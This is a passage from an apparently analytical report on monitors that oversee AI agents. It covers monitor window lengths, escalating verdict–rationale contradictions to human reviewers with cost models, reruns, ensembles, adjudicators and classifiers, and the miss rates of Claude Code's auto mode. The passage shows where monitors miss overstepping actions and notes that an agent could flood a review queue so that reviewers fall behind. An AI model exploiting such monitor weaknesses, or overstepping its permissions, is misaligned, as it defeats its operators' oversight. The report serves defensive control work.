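| Actions read at once | Llama-3.3-70B: errors caught | Llama-3.3-70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors caught | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

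Llama caught a larger share of errors with longer windows, but its performance didn't improve, because at eight actions it rejected nearly everything. The other five models rejected every correct retail plan at that length. All six models were best at telling faulty plans from correct ones when they read one or two actions, in both retail and app tasks.

Much of the problem arose because the actions in a window had not yet run, so the monitor couldn't see their results. When the researchers supplied the results, Llama's rejection rate for correct retail plans at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. The monitors had instructions not to treat a missing result as evidence of an error, and to name a specific fault whenever they rejected a plan. Llama still rejected one correct plan because an order "has not been observed yet". A rule of following the stricter signal would act on rationales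 like this one even if the verdict had cleared the plan.

Han and colleagues also tested a rule that rejected a plan if the monitor had rejected it at any of the five lengths. In retail, the rule rejected every correct plan for all six models. On the app tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 78% of correct plans under this rule, compared with 31% when it read one action at a time. The share of errors it caught rose only from 96.8% to 100%. If its mistakes at different lengths had been independent, the rule would have rejected 99% of correct plans, so here too the mistakes overlapped.

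The retail tasks had only 31 correct plans, while the app tasks had 200. The researchers also placed each error in the last action, where monitors found it most easily. In a separate test with eight retail actions, Qwen2.5-14B caught every error in the last position but only 24% of those in the fourth, so monitors with long windows would probably catch fewer errors in practice than the table suggests.

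A long window can still have the lowest expected cost if misses are much worse than false alarms. But in those cases it did only slightly better than rejecting every plan without using a monitor. Han and colleagues recommend escalating cases instead of giving the monitor more actions to read at once.

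## When should the disagreement go to a human?

A pipeline can escalate a contradiction to a person instead of acting on the verdict or the rationale. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a review costs, how accurate the reviewer is, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Escalation is a separate option only if a flag has some automatic effect, such as blocking a command. If people already open every flagged transcript, escalating under-enforcement cases is the same as using the stricter-signal rule, with the same break-even point of 396 false alarms.

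### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a flag blocks the agent's action. Let p be the share of contradictory cases that are real violations, and let M, F and R be the losses from a missed violation, a wrongful block and a review. The reviewer catches a share s of violations and wrongly blocks a share g of harmless cases.

| Choice | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|
| Clear automatically | pM |
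| Block automatically | (1 − p)F |
| Escalate | R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)gF |

Escalation is the best choice when it costs less than both of the others:

R + (1 − p)gF < psM, and R + p(1 − s)M < (1 − p)(1 − g)F

If the reviewer is perfect, a case should go to a human only when the review costs less than both pM and (1 − p)F, the expected losses from the two automatic choices.

The example company has 1,983 under-enforcement cases, 5 of which are violations. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes about 165 hours. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, a wrongful block costs $50 in lost work, and a missed violation costs M. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 90% of violations but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless cases. Clearing every case then costs 5M, blocking every case costs $98,900, and sending every case to the reviewer costs about $11,900 plus half of M.

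| Cost of a missed violation | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Less than about $2,600 | Clear all 1,983 |
| $2,600 to about $174,000 | Escalate |
| More than about $174,000 | Block all 1,983 |

The upper limit exists because the reviewer misses one violation in ten. If a miss would be disastrous, blocking everything is safer than relying on the reviewer. Escalation also loses its advantage when the agent can recover from a wrongful block in a minute or two, because a five-minute review takes longer than the recovery.

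Over-enforcement cases are a better use of a reviewer's time. There are about 304 of them, including 4 violations, and they take 25 hours to review. The verdict has already blocked these actions, so the reviewer mostly releases harmless work. With the same invented costs, about $1,500 of review time would prevent nearly $15,000 of wrongful blocks. Escalating these cases is the cheapest choice if a missed violation costs between about $500 and $33,000.

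### Reviewing fewer cases

An operator who can't spare 165 hours can review only some of the under-enforcement cases. The figures in the table are calculated assuming that the reviewer catches every violation and that the most severe tenth of the cases contains three of the five violations.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Hours | Violations found | Hours per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,983 | 165 | 5 | 33 |
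| A random tenth | 198 | 16.5 | 0.5 on average | 33 |
| The most severe tenth | 198 | 16.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Irreversible actions only | 41 | 3.4 | 2 | 1.7 |

It makes sense to set aside a small part of the review budget for random sampling, because it shows how many violations the other rules miss. It doesn't make reviews more efficient, since a random tenth has only a 41% chance of including any of the five violations.

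Ranking disagreements by severity requires a reliable measure of severity. The monitor's own score is a doubtful one, because Apollo Research found models that described serious violations and then gave them low scores. The type of action is more reliable, because software can recognise a deletion or an outgoing transfer without relying on the monitor's score.

Review capacity is also a limit in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI picks out posts for human moderators, and found that platforms reported having too few moderators to substantially reduce exposure to hate speech. A large reduction required roughly 1,000 moderators for German content and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

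Breast screening is an analogous case where researchers have measured the effects of sending disagreements to another reader. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Some programmes recall a woman for further tests if either reader asks, while others send disagreements to a third reader, the arbiter. In a systematic review, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts (2008) found that double reading with arbitration detected slightly more cancers than a single reader and recalled fewer women. Recalling whenever either reader asks can't reduce recalls below the first reader's number, but it catches any cancers that an arbiter would have dismissed. The analogy is loose because two radiologists' mistakes are partly independent, whereas a single model writes both the verdict and the rationale.

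### Is a contradiction the right trigger?

A pipeline could also escalate cases when the monitor has low confidence or several models disagree. No study appears to have directly compared these triggers with contradictions in a single monitor's output.

Most errors don't produce a contradiction, so a contradiction trigger misses them. The rationale supported 87% of the wrong verdicts that Mikhailov and colleagues checked. In the company's traffic, the trigger finds 5 of the 20 missed violations. It also can't escalate more cases than there are contradictions, whereas a confidence threshold can escalate as many as the reviewers have time for.

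Low confidence can be a poor guide to which cases are wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared triggers for escalating content moderation decisions to a human, assuming that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected error. With a perfect reviewer, escalation is worthwhile only if more than 64% of the escalated cases are errors. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, the published scores imply that about a third of the cases chosen by a confidence threshold were errors. A small model trained to predict errors from several signals did better, at about 70%.

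The paper reports that this learned trigger cut the cost from $127 with no escalation to $38, but its formula subtracts the cost of each caught error twice. Subtracting it once puts the learned trigger at about $125 and the confidence threshold at well over $200. So the learned trigger roughly broke even, and the threshold cost much more than never asking a person. Escalation might save more for a safety monitor, because a missed intrusion can cost thousands of times as much as a review.

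The signals in the learned trigger included two special answers for cases the model couldn't decide, one for missing evidence and one for gaps in the policy. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using the gaps to improve the policy. A similar split would suit contradictions. If a rationale describes a breach and the verdict seems to apply an unwritten exemption, the person who maintains the policy can decide whether to allow that exemption in all similar cases.

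In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) come closest to testing contradiction as a trigger for human review. They had five copies of a model judge 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They looked for posts on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. A signal based on this pattern predicted disagreement among human annotators with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the copies' votes and 0.61 for one copy's stated confidence.

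This is encouraging, but the signal predicted disagreement among people, not errors by the model. It also depended on giving the copies different priorities. When all five had the same prompt, the signal was no better than measuring how much their reasons differed. A contradiction within one output might therefore be less informative. Using disagreement alone as the trigger would also have sent a lot of posts to human review, since fewer than four of the five copies agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts.

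An operator can find out which trigger catches more errors for a particular monitor by having people review equal numbers of cases from each, such as 300 contradictions and the 300 least confident cases. If the contradictions include more wrong verdicts, they are the better cases to review first. It also helps to check how many errors both triggers caught, because the one that finds fewer may still find some that the other misses.

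### Setting an error rate in advance

Research on selective evaluation starts from the error rate that the operator will accept. The judge decides only the cases it is confident about and abstains on the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that the judge's decisions come with a statistical guarantee:

probability that the judge agrees with people, when its confidence is at or above the threshold ≥ 1 − α

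α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement between the judge and people. To find the threshold, the researchers collected about 500 cases with human labels. They began with a very strict threshold, counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above it, and calculated a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They then loosened the threshold step by step and stopped before the upper limit exceeded α. The labeled cases are a random sample, so the guarantee can fail by bad luck. The researchers set the chance of that at 10%.

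The method works with any measure of confidence that tends to be higher when the judge is right, but a poor measure forces the judge to abstain more often. GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities overstated its agreement with people. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one dataset this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10.

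They also saved money by starting with a cheap judge and passing uncertain cases to stronger judges. If no judge's confidence was high enough, the case stayed undecided.

| Target agreement | Task | Cases decided | Test runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Comparing chatbot answers | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| 85% | Comparing chatbot answers | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| 90% | Comparing summaries | 55.7% | 90.8% |

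When GPT-4 judged every chatbot comparison, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time and met the 80% target in only 13.9% of runs. The guarantee requires leaving some cases undecided, and their share rose from 22% to 44% across the three rows. Those cases were also harder for people. On chatbot answers, human annotators agreed with the majority 81.5% of the time on cases where the judges abstained and 90.2% on the others. An operator who measures reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases will probably overestimate it on escalated ones.

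Later work has tried to improve the confidence measure. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that the guarantee assumes disagreement becomes less likely as confidence rises, which isn't always true. They train a separate confidence estimator. *SCOPE* (2026) adjusts its estimate for judges' biases, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

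*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has an uncertain judge search the web and try again before abstaining. In tests on factual questions with a 20% error limit, this raised the share of cases that one small judge could decide from 7% to 82% on a set of Google search questions. With a 5% limit, none of the judges decided more than 21% of the cases on any of the four question sets, and often they decided almost none. The paper marks the remaining cases for human review but doesn't test what people would do with them.

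The guarantee can be nearly useless for a safety monitor if it covers all decisions together. A monitor that clears all 100,000 of the company's transcripts agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time but misses every violation. The operator would need a separate limit on the share of cleared transcripts that contain violations. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1 in 5,000, roughly the monitor's current rate, reviewers would have to check about 15,000 cleared transcripts and find no violations.

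The labelled cases also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will see later. Jung and colleagues' guarantee held up when they calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, but a model trying to get past a monitor would be a harder test.

### What the reviewer should see

The escalation condition assumes that the reviewer adds information. If the reviewer agrees with whatever the monitor wrote, the company pays for a review that only repeats the monitor's judgment.

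*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts in a simulated social network and had to choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. When the AI was wrong, 46% of the first group and 74% of the second chose the right law. When it was right, the figures were 87% and 82%, and the second group took about half a minute longer, with a median of nearly four minutes.

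Participants found it harder to resist a suggested law that was close to correct than one that had nothing to do with the post. When a monitor's rationale is wrong, it is also likely to be close to correct, for instance by accusing an agent of using a password without permission when it used the password with permission. The participants were lay people, though, and professional reviewers who know the policy might resist such errors better.

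Professionals also use explanations differently depending on the task. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts, and structured explanations made them faster. Speed is only useful if moderators stay accurate, which is harder to establish. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked an AI judge's findings about product images in video advertisements and accepted 75% of them. Measured against labels that reviewers gave without seeing the findings, the judge's precision was only 46%. Over-trust could explain some of the difference, but the findings may also have pointed reviewers to real faults they would otherwise have missed.

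In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to studying a reviewer who receives escalated cases. They built an AI fact-checker and tested it on 1,918 sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

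The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's output for the uncertain sentences. Without any help, individual raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Seeing the AI's reasoning and judgment raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Seeing only search results and direct quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and left it roughly unchanged, at 64.0%, when the AI was wrong. A majority vote of raters who saw only the search results and quotations was right 91.3% of the time overall.

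After the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with the AI's judgment and confidence made them perform worse than raters with no assistance. An operator should therefore repeat such a test as reviewers gain experience.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 low-confidence questions. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference on the 76 questions where it was wrong.

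A contradiction gives a human reviewer arguments for both sides, but that may not be enough to help them judge correctly. Jain and colleagues showed raters two complete AI arguments for opposite conclusions. The raters were no more likely to be misled than without help, but they were no more accurate either.

These results favour showing the reviewer the case before the monitor's verdict and rationale. The reviewer would read the policy, the user's request and the relevant steps of the transcript, then record a provisional decision. Only then could the interface reveal the monitor's specific claim, such as "the agent used a credential nobody gave it", and ask whether the transcript supports it. The reviewer can still change the decision, and the operator can track how often that happens and check whether the changes are improvements.

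Deciding first helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 199-person experiment in which measures that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance without eliminating it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three such measures failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also mentions five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A rationale that points to an exact step in the transcript is therefore more useful than a page of general reasoning.

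Showing the case first also takes longer, especially if the transcript has hundreds of steps. At fifteen minutes a case, the company's 165 hours would become almost 500. Highlighting the step the rationale mentions saves time, but the reviewer may then overlook a violation elsewhere. One compromise is to use highlights for most cases and have a second reviewer read a small sample in full.

### While the case waits

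Until someone answers, the pipeline can hold the action, let it proceed, or let the agent continue with limits. If every under-enforcement case in the example waited four hours, 1,978 harmless tasks would be delayed by a total of almost 8,000 hours. Holding only the irreversible actions would reduce the total delay to about 155 hours. Letting actions proceed avoids the delay, but a reviewer who later finds a violation may be unable to reverse it.

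Limiting what the agent can do can often avoid both the delay of holding an action and the risk of allowing it. The agent might keep reading files and running tests on a copy of the database, but be unable to delete anything or send data outside the company. The software could also take a backup before a risky change, so that the change can be undone and there is much less reason to hold it. Backups help less when the risk is a message to a customer or a leaked password.

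OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that OpenAI runs while an agent is working. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for cases in which the agent may have misread its instructions before doing something consequential. The monitor runs separately from the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the action.

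The system can block an agent's further steps if the developer's application connects to the model in one of several ways that preserve the conversation and that OpenAI can track. For other requests through the same interface, it can send an alert but doesn't stop the agent automatically. It doesn't cover requests through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

When the system blocks a request, OpenAI tells developers to stop all further actions in that conversation, keep the records and not retry automatically. The person responsible for the task should then compare what the agent did with what they wanted. OpenAI warns that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed. But it provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can end a long task even if a person clears it within minutes.

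The reviewer may also have little information, because the alert's reason can be empty and otherwise gives only a category of concern. Developers who want people to check a specific claim need to keep their own logs of what the agent did. OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems.

Any system that waits for human review needs a default for cases that nobody gets to. Suppose that the company's 100,000 transcripts are one week's traffic and that it has one full-time reviewer. That person can handle about 480 of the 1,983 under-enforcement cases in 40 hours. The other 1,500 or so will get the default, and they will include about four of the five violations if the reviewer takes cases in random order. Even if the company's policy is to send every such case to a human, it will mostly be trusting the verdict if the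 default is to clear, or using the stricter-signal rule if the default is to block.

The default when no reviewer responds in time should therefore depend on whether the action can be reversed. An irreversible action can expire unapproved, with a message that tells the user why and how to request it again. A reversible one can go ahead and stay in the queue for later review. Approving everything after a timeout is risky if an agent can influence the queue, because the agent could fill it with suspicious but harmless actions and wait for the reviewers to fall behind.

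## Does asking again, or asking other models, settle it?

Checking with another model costs far less than asking a person. In the earlier example, a five-minute human review costs $5, while the single models that Apollo Research recommends for scoring coding transcripts cost between $0.04 and $0.42 per transcript. An operator can run the same monitor again, combine the scores or votes of several monitors, ask another model to choose between the verdict and the rationale, or train a small classifier to weigh them. Each method corrects some errors, but all do poorly when the models misread a case in the same way.

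### Running the same monitor again

Resampling, or running the monitor again on the same input, helps if the contradiction came from a random slip. The earlier monitor, for example, favours "flag" but prints "clear" 18% of the time. If the operator runs it three times and takes the majority label, that label is wrong about 9% of the time. With five runs, it is wrong less than 5% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes errors more common if the monitor favours the wrong label. A monitor that clears a real violation in 82% of runs will clear it in 91% of majority votes of three runs.

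In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each on the same inputs. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, agreement between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Qwen chose the better of two chatbot conversations, its three runs gave the same answer in only 61.3% of cases.

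Majority votes improved accuracy on the summaries a little:

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With sampling off (a temperature of zero), the answers were no better than those of an average run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this setting makes judges worse, though the drops are no bigger than the normal variation between runs.

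Asking again helps less with stronger models because their verdicts have less randomness to remove. Apollo Research found that repeated calls did little for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. A judge can also be consistent but biased, and asking it again would then repeat the bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two in production use that almost always repeated their verdicts but were strongly biased by the order of the answers.

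Reruns are still useful for finding out why a contradiction occurred. If it disappears in four of five reruns, it was probably a slip. If the monitor keeps describing a stolen password and keeps clearing the case, it is probably applying a threshold or an exemption that its reasoning doesn't state. More reruns won't show whether that threshold or exemption is valid.

### Using the whole score distribution

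If the monitor gives a score, the operator can get much of the benefit of many reruns from a single one. The model assigns a probability to every possible score before it prints one, so software can calculate the average directly:

expected score = sum of (each score × its probability)

Suppose a monitor prints a score of 5 for each of two transcripts. For the first, it gave a 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 8, which averages 6.2. For the second, it gave 90% to 5 and 10% to 4, which averages 4.9. A threshold of 6 would flag the first transcript if applied to the averages, but neither transcript if applied to the printed scores.

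Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had judges score answers on a 100-point scale and used the expected score. Llama 3.1 70B's scores then conflicted with its own choices in direct comparisons 14.9% of the time, down from 23.3%. They also combined the probabilities from comparing each pair of answers in both orders, which reduced the share of five-answer sets with inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, from 15.2% to 4.4%.

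Accuracy improved much less than consistency. Llama's direct comparisons matched the human-reviewed labels 81.6% of the time, up from 80.4%. Conflicts also fell partly because of how the researchers defined them. If the judge gave two answers equal scores but preferred one of them, that counted as a conflict, and fractional scores are rarely equal.

The method may also help less with monitors that reason before scoring. Chegini and colleagues found that scores cluster near the extremes after reasoning, which leaves little variation to average over.

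### Averaging different models

Different models can correct each other's mistakes, but only to the extent that they make different ones. Suppose n monitors each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two monitors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

This is because the sum of the errors has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by n². For three monitors:

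| Correlation between errors | Variance remaining | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 27% |
| 0.78 | 85% | 8% |

Adding more monitors can't reduce the variance below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.78, even a thousand monitors would leave 78% of it.

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every monitor scores two points too low, the average will also be two points too low. But if one tends to score too low and another too high, their errors offset each other in the average, which is a good reason to combine models with different biases.

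Among the 16 models Apollo Research studied, errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Averaging different models consistently beat repeated runs of one model, and the best combinations of two or three always included models from more than one company.

Combining models reduced the error only slightly. GPT-5.5, the single model with the lowest average error, was off from the reference scores by 0.90 points. Adding Opus 4.8 reduced this to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as well brought it to 0.82. The figures for combinations are also optimistic, because Apollo Research chose the best combinations using the same transcripts it used to score them.

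Averaging can undo a correct flag. In the earlier example of the unrequested production run, GPT-5.5 gave a 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and Opus 4.8 a 5, for an average of 6 against a reference score of 8. For the harmless public token, the same models gave 7, 1 and 3, an average of 3.7. With a threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 alone would have flagged both cases, while the average clears both. With a threshold of 6, the average correctly flags only the production run. An operator who replaces one monitor with an average therefore has to set the threshold again.

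Those three models together cost $0.89 a transcript, or $89,000 for the example company's 100,000 transcripts. Running them only on the 1,983 under-enforcement cases would cost about $1,800. A cheap pair, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, could score all 100,000 for $4,400.

### Why votes often fail to help

The results for voting are less encouraging. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues took the majority vote of the five best judges and got an F1 score of 48.9, averaged over the three possible verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 49.4. A majority vote of all twelve judges scored 45.7.

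The judges made many of the same mistakes. When one of the top five was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, compared with 38% overall. If 38% is the usual error rate, the correlation between errors is about 0.5:

(69% − 38%) ÷ (100% − 38%) = 0.5

On 8.9% of comparisons, all five chose the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, so no voting rule could have produced the right answer.

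Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and 100 people had labelled each item. On one dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best judge. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed on an item in the first dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time.

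Kohli converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On 400 general pairs, the majority vote was right 93.3% of the time and the average judge 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average judge 71%.

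Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, which raised the effective number to 3.8 on the general pairs. The combined panel's vote was right on 91.5% of those pairs, less often than the vote of the three leading models. On the safety pairs, it was right 71.3% of the time, more often than the vote of those three.

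### Why averages and votes give different results

Several differences between the studies could explain why Apollo Research found a benefit and the others mostly didn't. Averaging uses the size of each score, so a severe monitor can offset a lenient one, while voting ignores size, so two worse judges can outvote a good one. The studies also measured improvement differently. A small improvement in an average score reduces the measured error a little, but an improvement in a vote counts only if it changes the winner.

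The reference labels may matter more. Apollo Research's labels came from a pipeline of several models, so a mistake that most models share could end up in the reference score and count as correct. An average of several models might also match the pipeline better simply because the pipeline combined several models too. PRIMEAPE used human labels, which expose shared mistakes.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* shows how large this effect could be. In that 2026 study, two small judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Either judge would therefore seem much more accurate if the other supplied the labels. Apollo Research's reference scores are probably far better, because they closely matched the researchers' own judgment, but the researchers acknowledge that the setup is circular.

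The choice of comparison also affects the result. Apollo Research reports the best of many combinations, which favours ensembles. Mikhailov et al. and Kohli compare panels with whichever single judge did best on the same data. This favours single judges, because an operator doesn't know in advance which judge will do best. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes this bias. In its results, the median of three judges never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

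Someone could distinguish between these explanations by averaging severity scores and comparing the averages with human labels. Until then, an operator has better grounds for averaging scores than for taking votes, but should test the average on human-labelled cases. The correlations are also worth measuring, because models from different companies don't necessarily err independently. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

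### When one judge dissents

A majority vote can hide the one judge that noticed a problem. *Cherry-pick Override* examined 27 cases in which a three-judge panel wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence. In 14, all three judges made the same mistake. In the other 13, the majority overruled a judge that had recognised the conflict.

An operator can require more agreement before clearing a case, but this leaves more cases undecided. *Theoria* (2026) tested three AI checkers that certify answers to difficult exam questions:

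| Rule for certifying an answer | Certified answers that were right | Share of questions certified |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.0% | 36% |
| At least two agree | 93.6% | 59% |
| Any one is enough | 89.3% | 76% |

If all three monitors have to clear a case, fewer violations get through, but someone has to deal with the many cases on which they disagree. Certifying an answer is like clearing a case, and there the majority rule was barely better than the best single checker, which was right on 93.3% of the answers it certified and covered 57% of the questions.

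### Letting another model decide

The operator can also give the verdict and rationale to a second model and let it decide between them. The second model needs the policy and the transcript too, because without them it can only judge which of the two is more convincing.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. Another language model then read the debates and could overturn the majority, but it overturned more correct answers than wrong ones, so accuracy fell.

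An adjudicator for a monitor faces particularly hard cases, because each has already confused one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives some idea of the risk of shared errors. On health questions that one model had got wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. The study estimates that the figure would have been 27.5% if the errors were independent.

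Suppose the example company sends its 1,983 under-enforcement cases to an adjudicator that normally catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. It would flag 4 of the 5 violations and 99 harmless cases, or about 25 false alarms for each violation caught, compared with 396 under the stricter-signal rule. If its false-positive rate doubled on these difficult cases, that would rise to about 50, which is still a large improvement. As with human reviewers, though, the operator has to measure the adjudicator's errors on the contradictions themselves.

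Asking other models will not settle every dispute. In *Theoria*, a panel of four strong models reviewed nine cases where the certified answer differed from the official one, and six remained ambiguous.

### Training a small classifier

A small classifier can learn from labelled cases how much weight the verdict, the score and the implied verdict deserve. A simple version is logistic regression:

log-odds of a violation = b₀ + b₁ × verdict + b₂ × score + b₃ × implied verdict

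The classifier's advantage depends on what it receives. With only the verdict and the implied verdict, there are just four kinds of case. In the example company, they look like this:

| Verdict | Implied verdict | Cases | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 775 | 76 | 9.8% |
| Flag | Clear | 304 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Clear | Flag | 1,983 | 5 | 0.25% |
| Clear | Clear | 96,938 | 15 | 0.015% |

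The classifier can only rank these groups and choose how many to flag. Depending on that cutoff, it flags only when both the verdict and the rationale are alarming, follows the verdict, applies the stricter-signal rule, or flags everything. It improves on those rules only if it has more information, such as the score or the type of action. For instance, it might learn that a score of 4 is more worrying when the rationale names a specific violation.

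In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train regression models on a judge's rationale and score to predict human scores. This approach suits the monitors that describe violations correctly but score them too low, because a regression model can learn to correct scores that are consistently too low.

He and colleagues also got better results using a trained classifier as adjudicator than using a language model. The classifier used 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. When it overturned a majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. But they chose its thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure the gain, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new debates.

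A classifier can't recover information that none of its inputs contain. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and modelling each one's typical errors. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. *From Description to Score* (2025) had better results combining six models' ratings of software vulnerabilities. Its classifiers beat the best single model on every part of the rating, though on one part by only 0.24 points.

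The main bottleneck is a shortage of labelled violations. The company's 100,000 transcripts contain only five under-enforcement violations, far too few to train a classifier on, so the operator would have to plant more. If half of the training cases are violations but only 0.1% of real cases are, the operator also has to subtract about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, from the classifier's log-odds. Otherwise the classifier will greatly overestimate the chance of a violation.

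### A fast label, then a reasoned review

Claude Code's auto mode also asks the same model twice, but with different instructions. The first pass produces a quick label, and the second is a reasoned review of anything the first pass blocked. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the software can reuse most of the first pass's computation.

Anthropic's error rates show that the second look adds information. The second look released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first pass had blocked, but only about 11% of the real overstepping actions and 4% of the synthetic data leaks. Repeating the first pass would probably not separate harmless actions from harmful ones nearly as well.

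But the second pass doesn't review actions that the first pass allowed, so it can correct wrongful blocks but not missed violations. To catch more violations, the operator would also have to send some allowed actions for a reasoned review.

Error rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overstepping actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some actions, such as edits to project files, never reach the monitor, but it still missed 70% of the overstepping actions that did. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people checked its labels, but many of the labels must have been close calls.

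Giving the monitor more facts may help more than asking for another opinion. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic violations, Anthropic responded mainly by telling the monitor more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved changes. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the monitor then caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would have caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

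## Can the rationale's claim be checked against evidence?

An operator can treat the rationale as a list of factual claims and test each one against files, logs or running code. If a monitor writes that an agent deleted a customer table, the operator can usually confirm or refute this by checking the database, whatever the verdict was. More runs and more models only add judgments about the case.

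### Which claims can be tested

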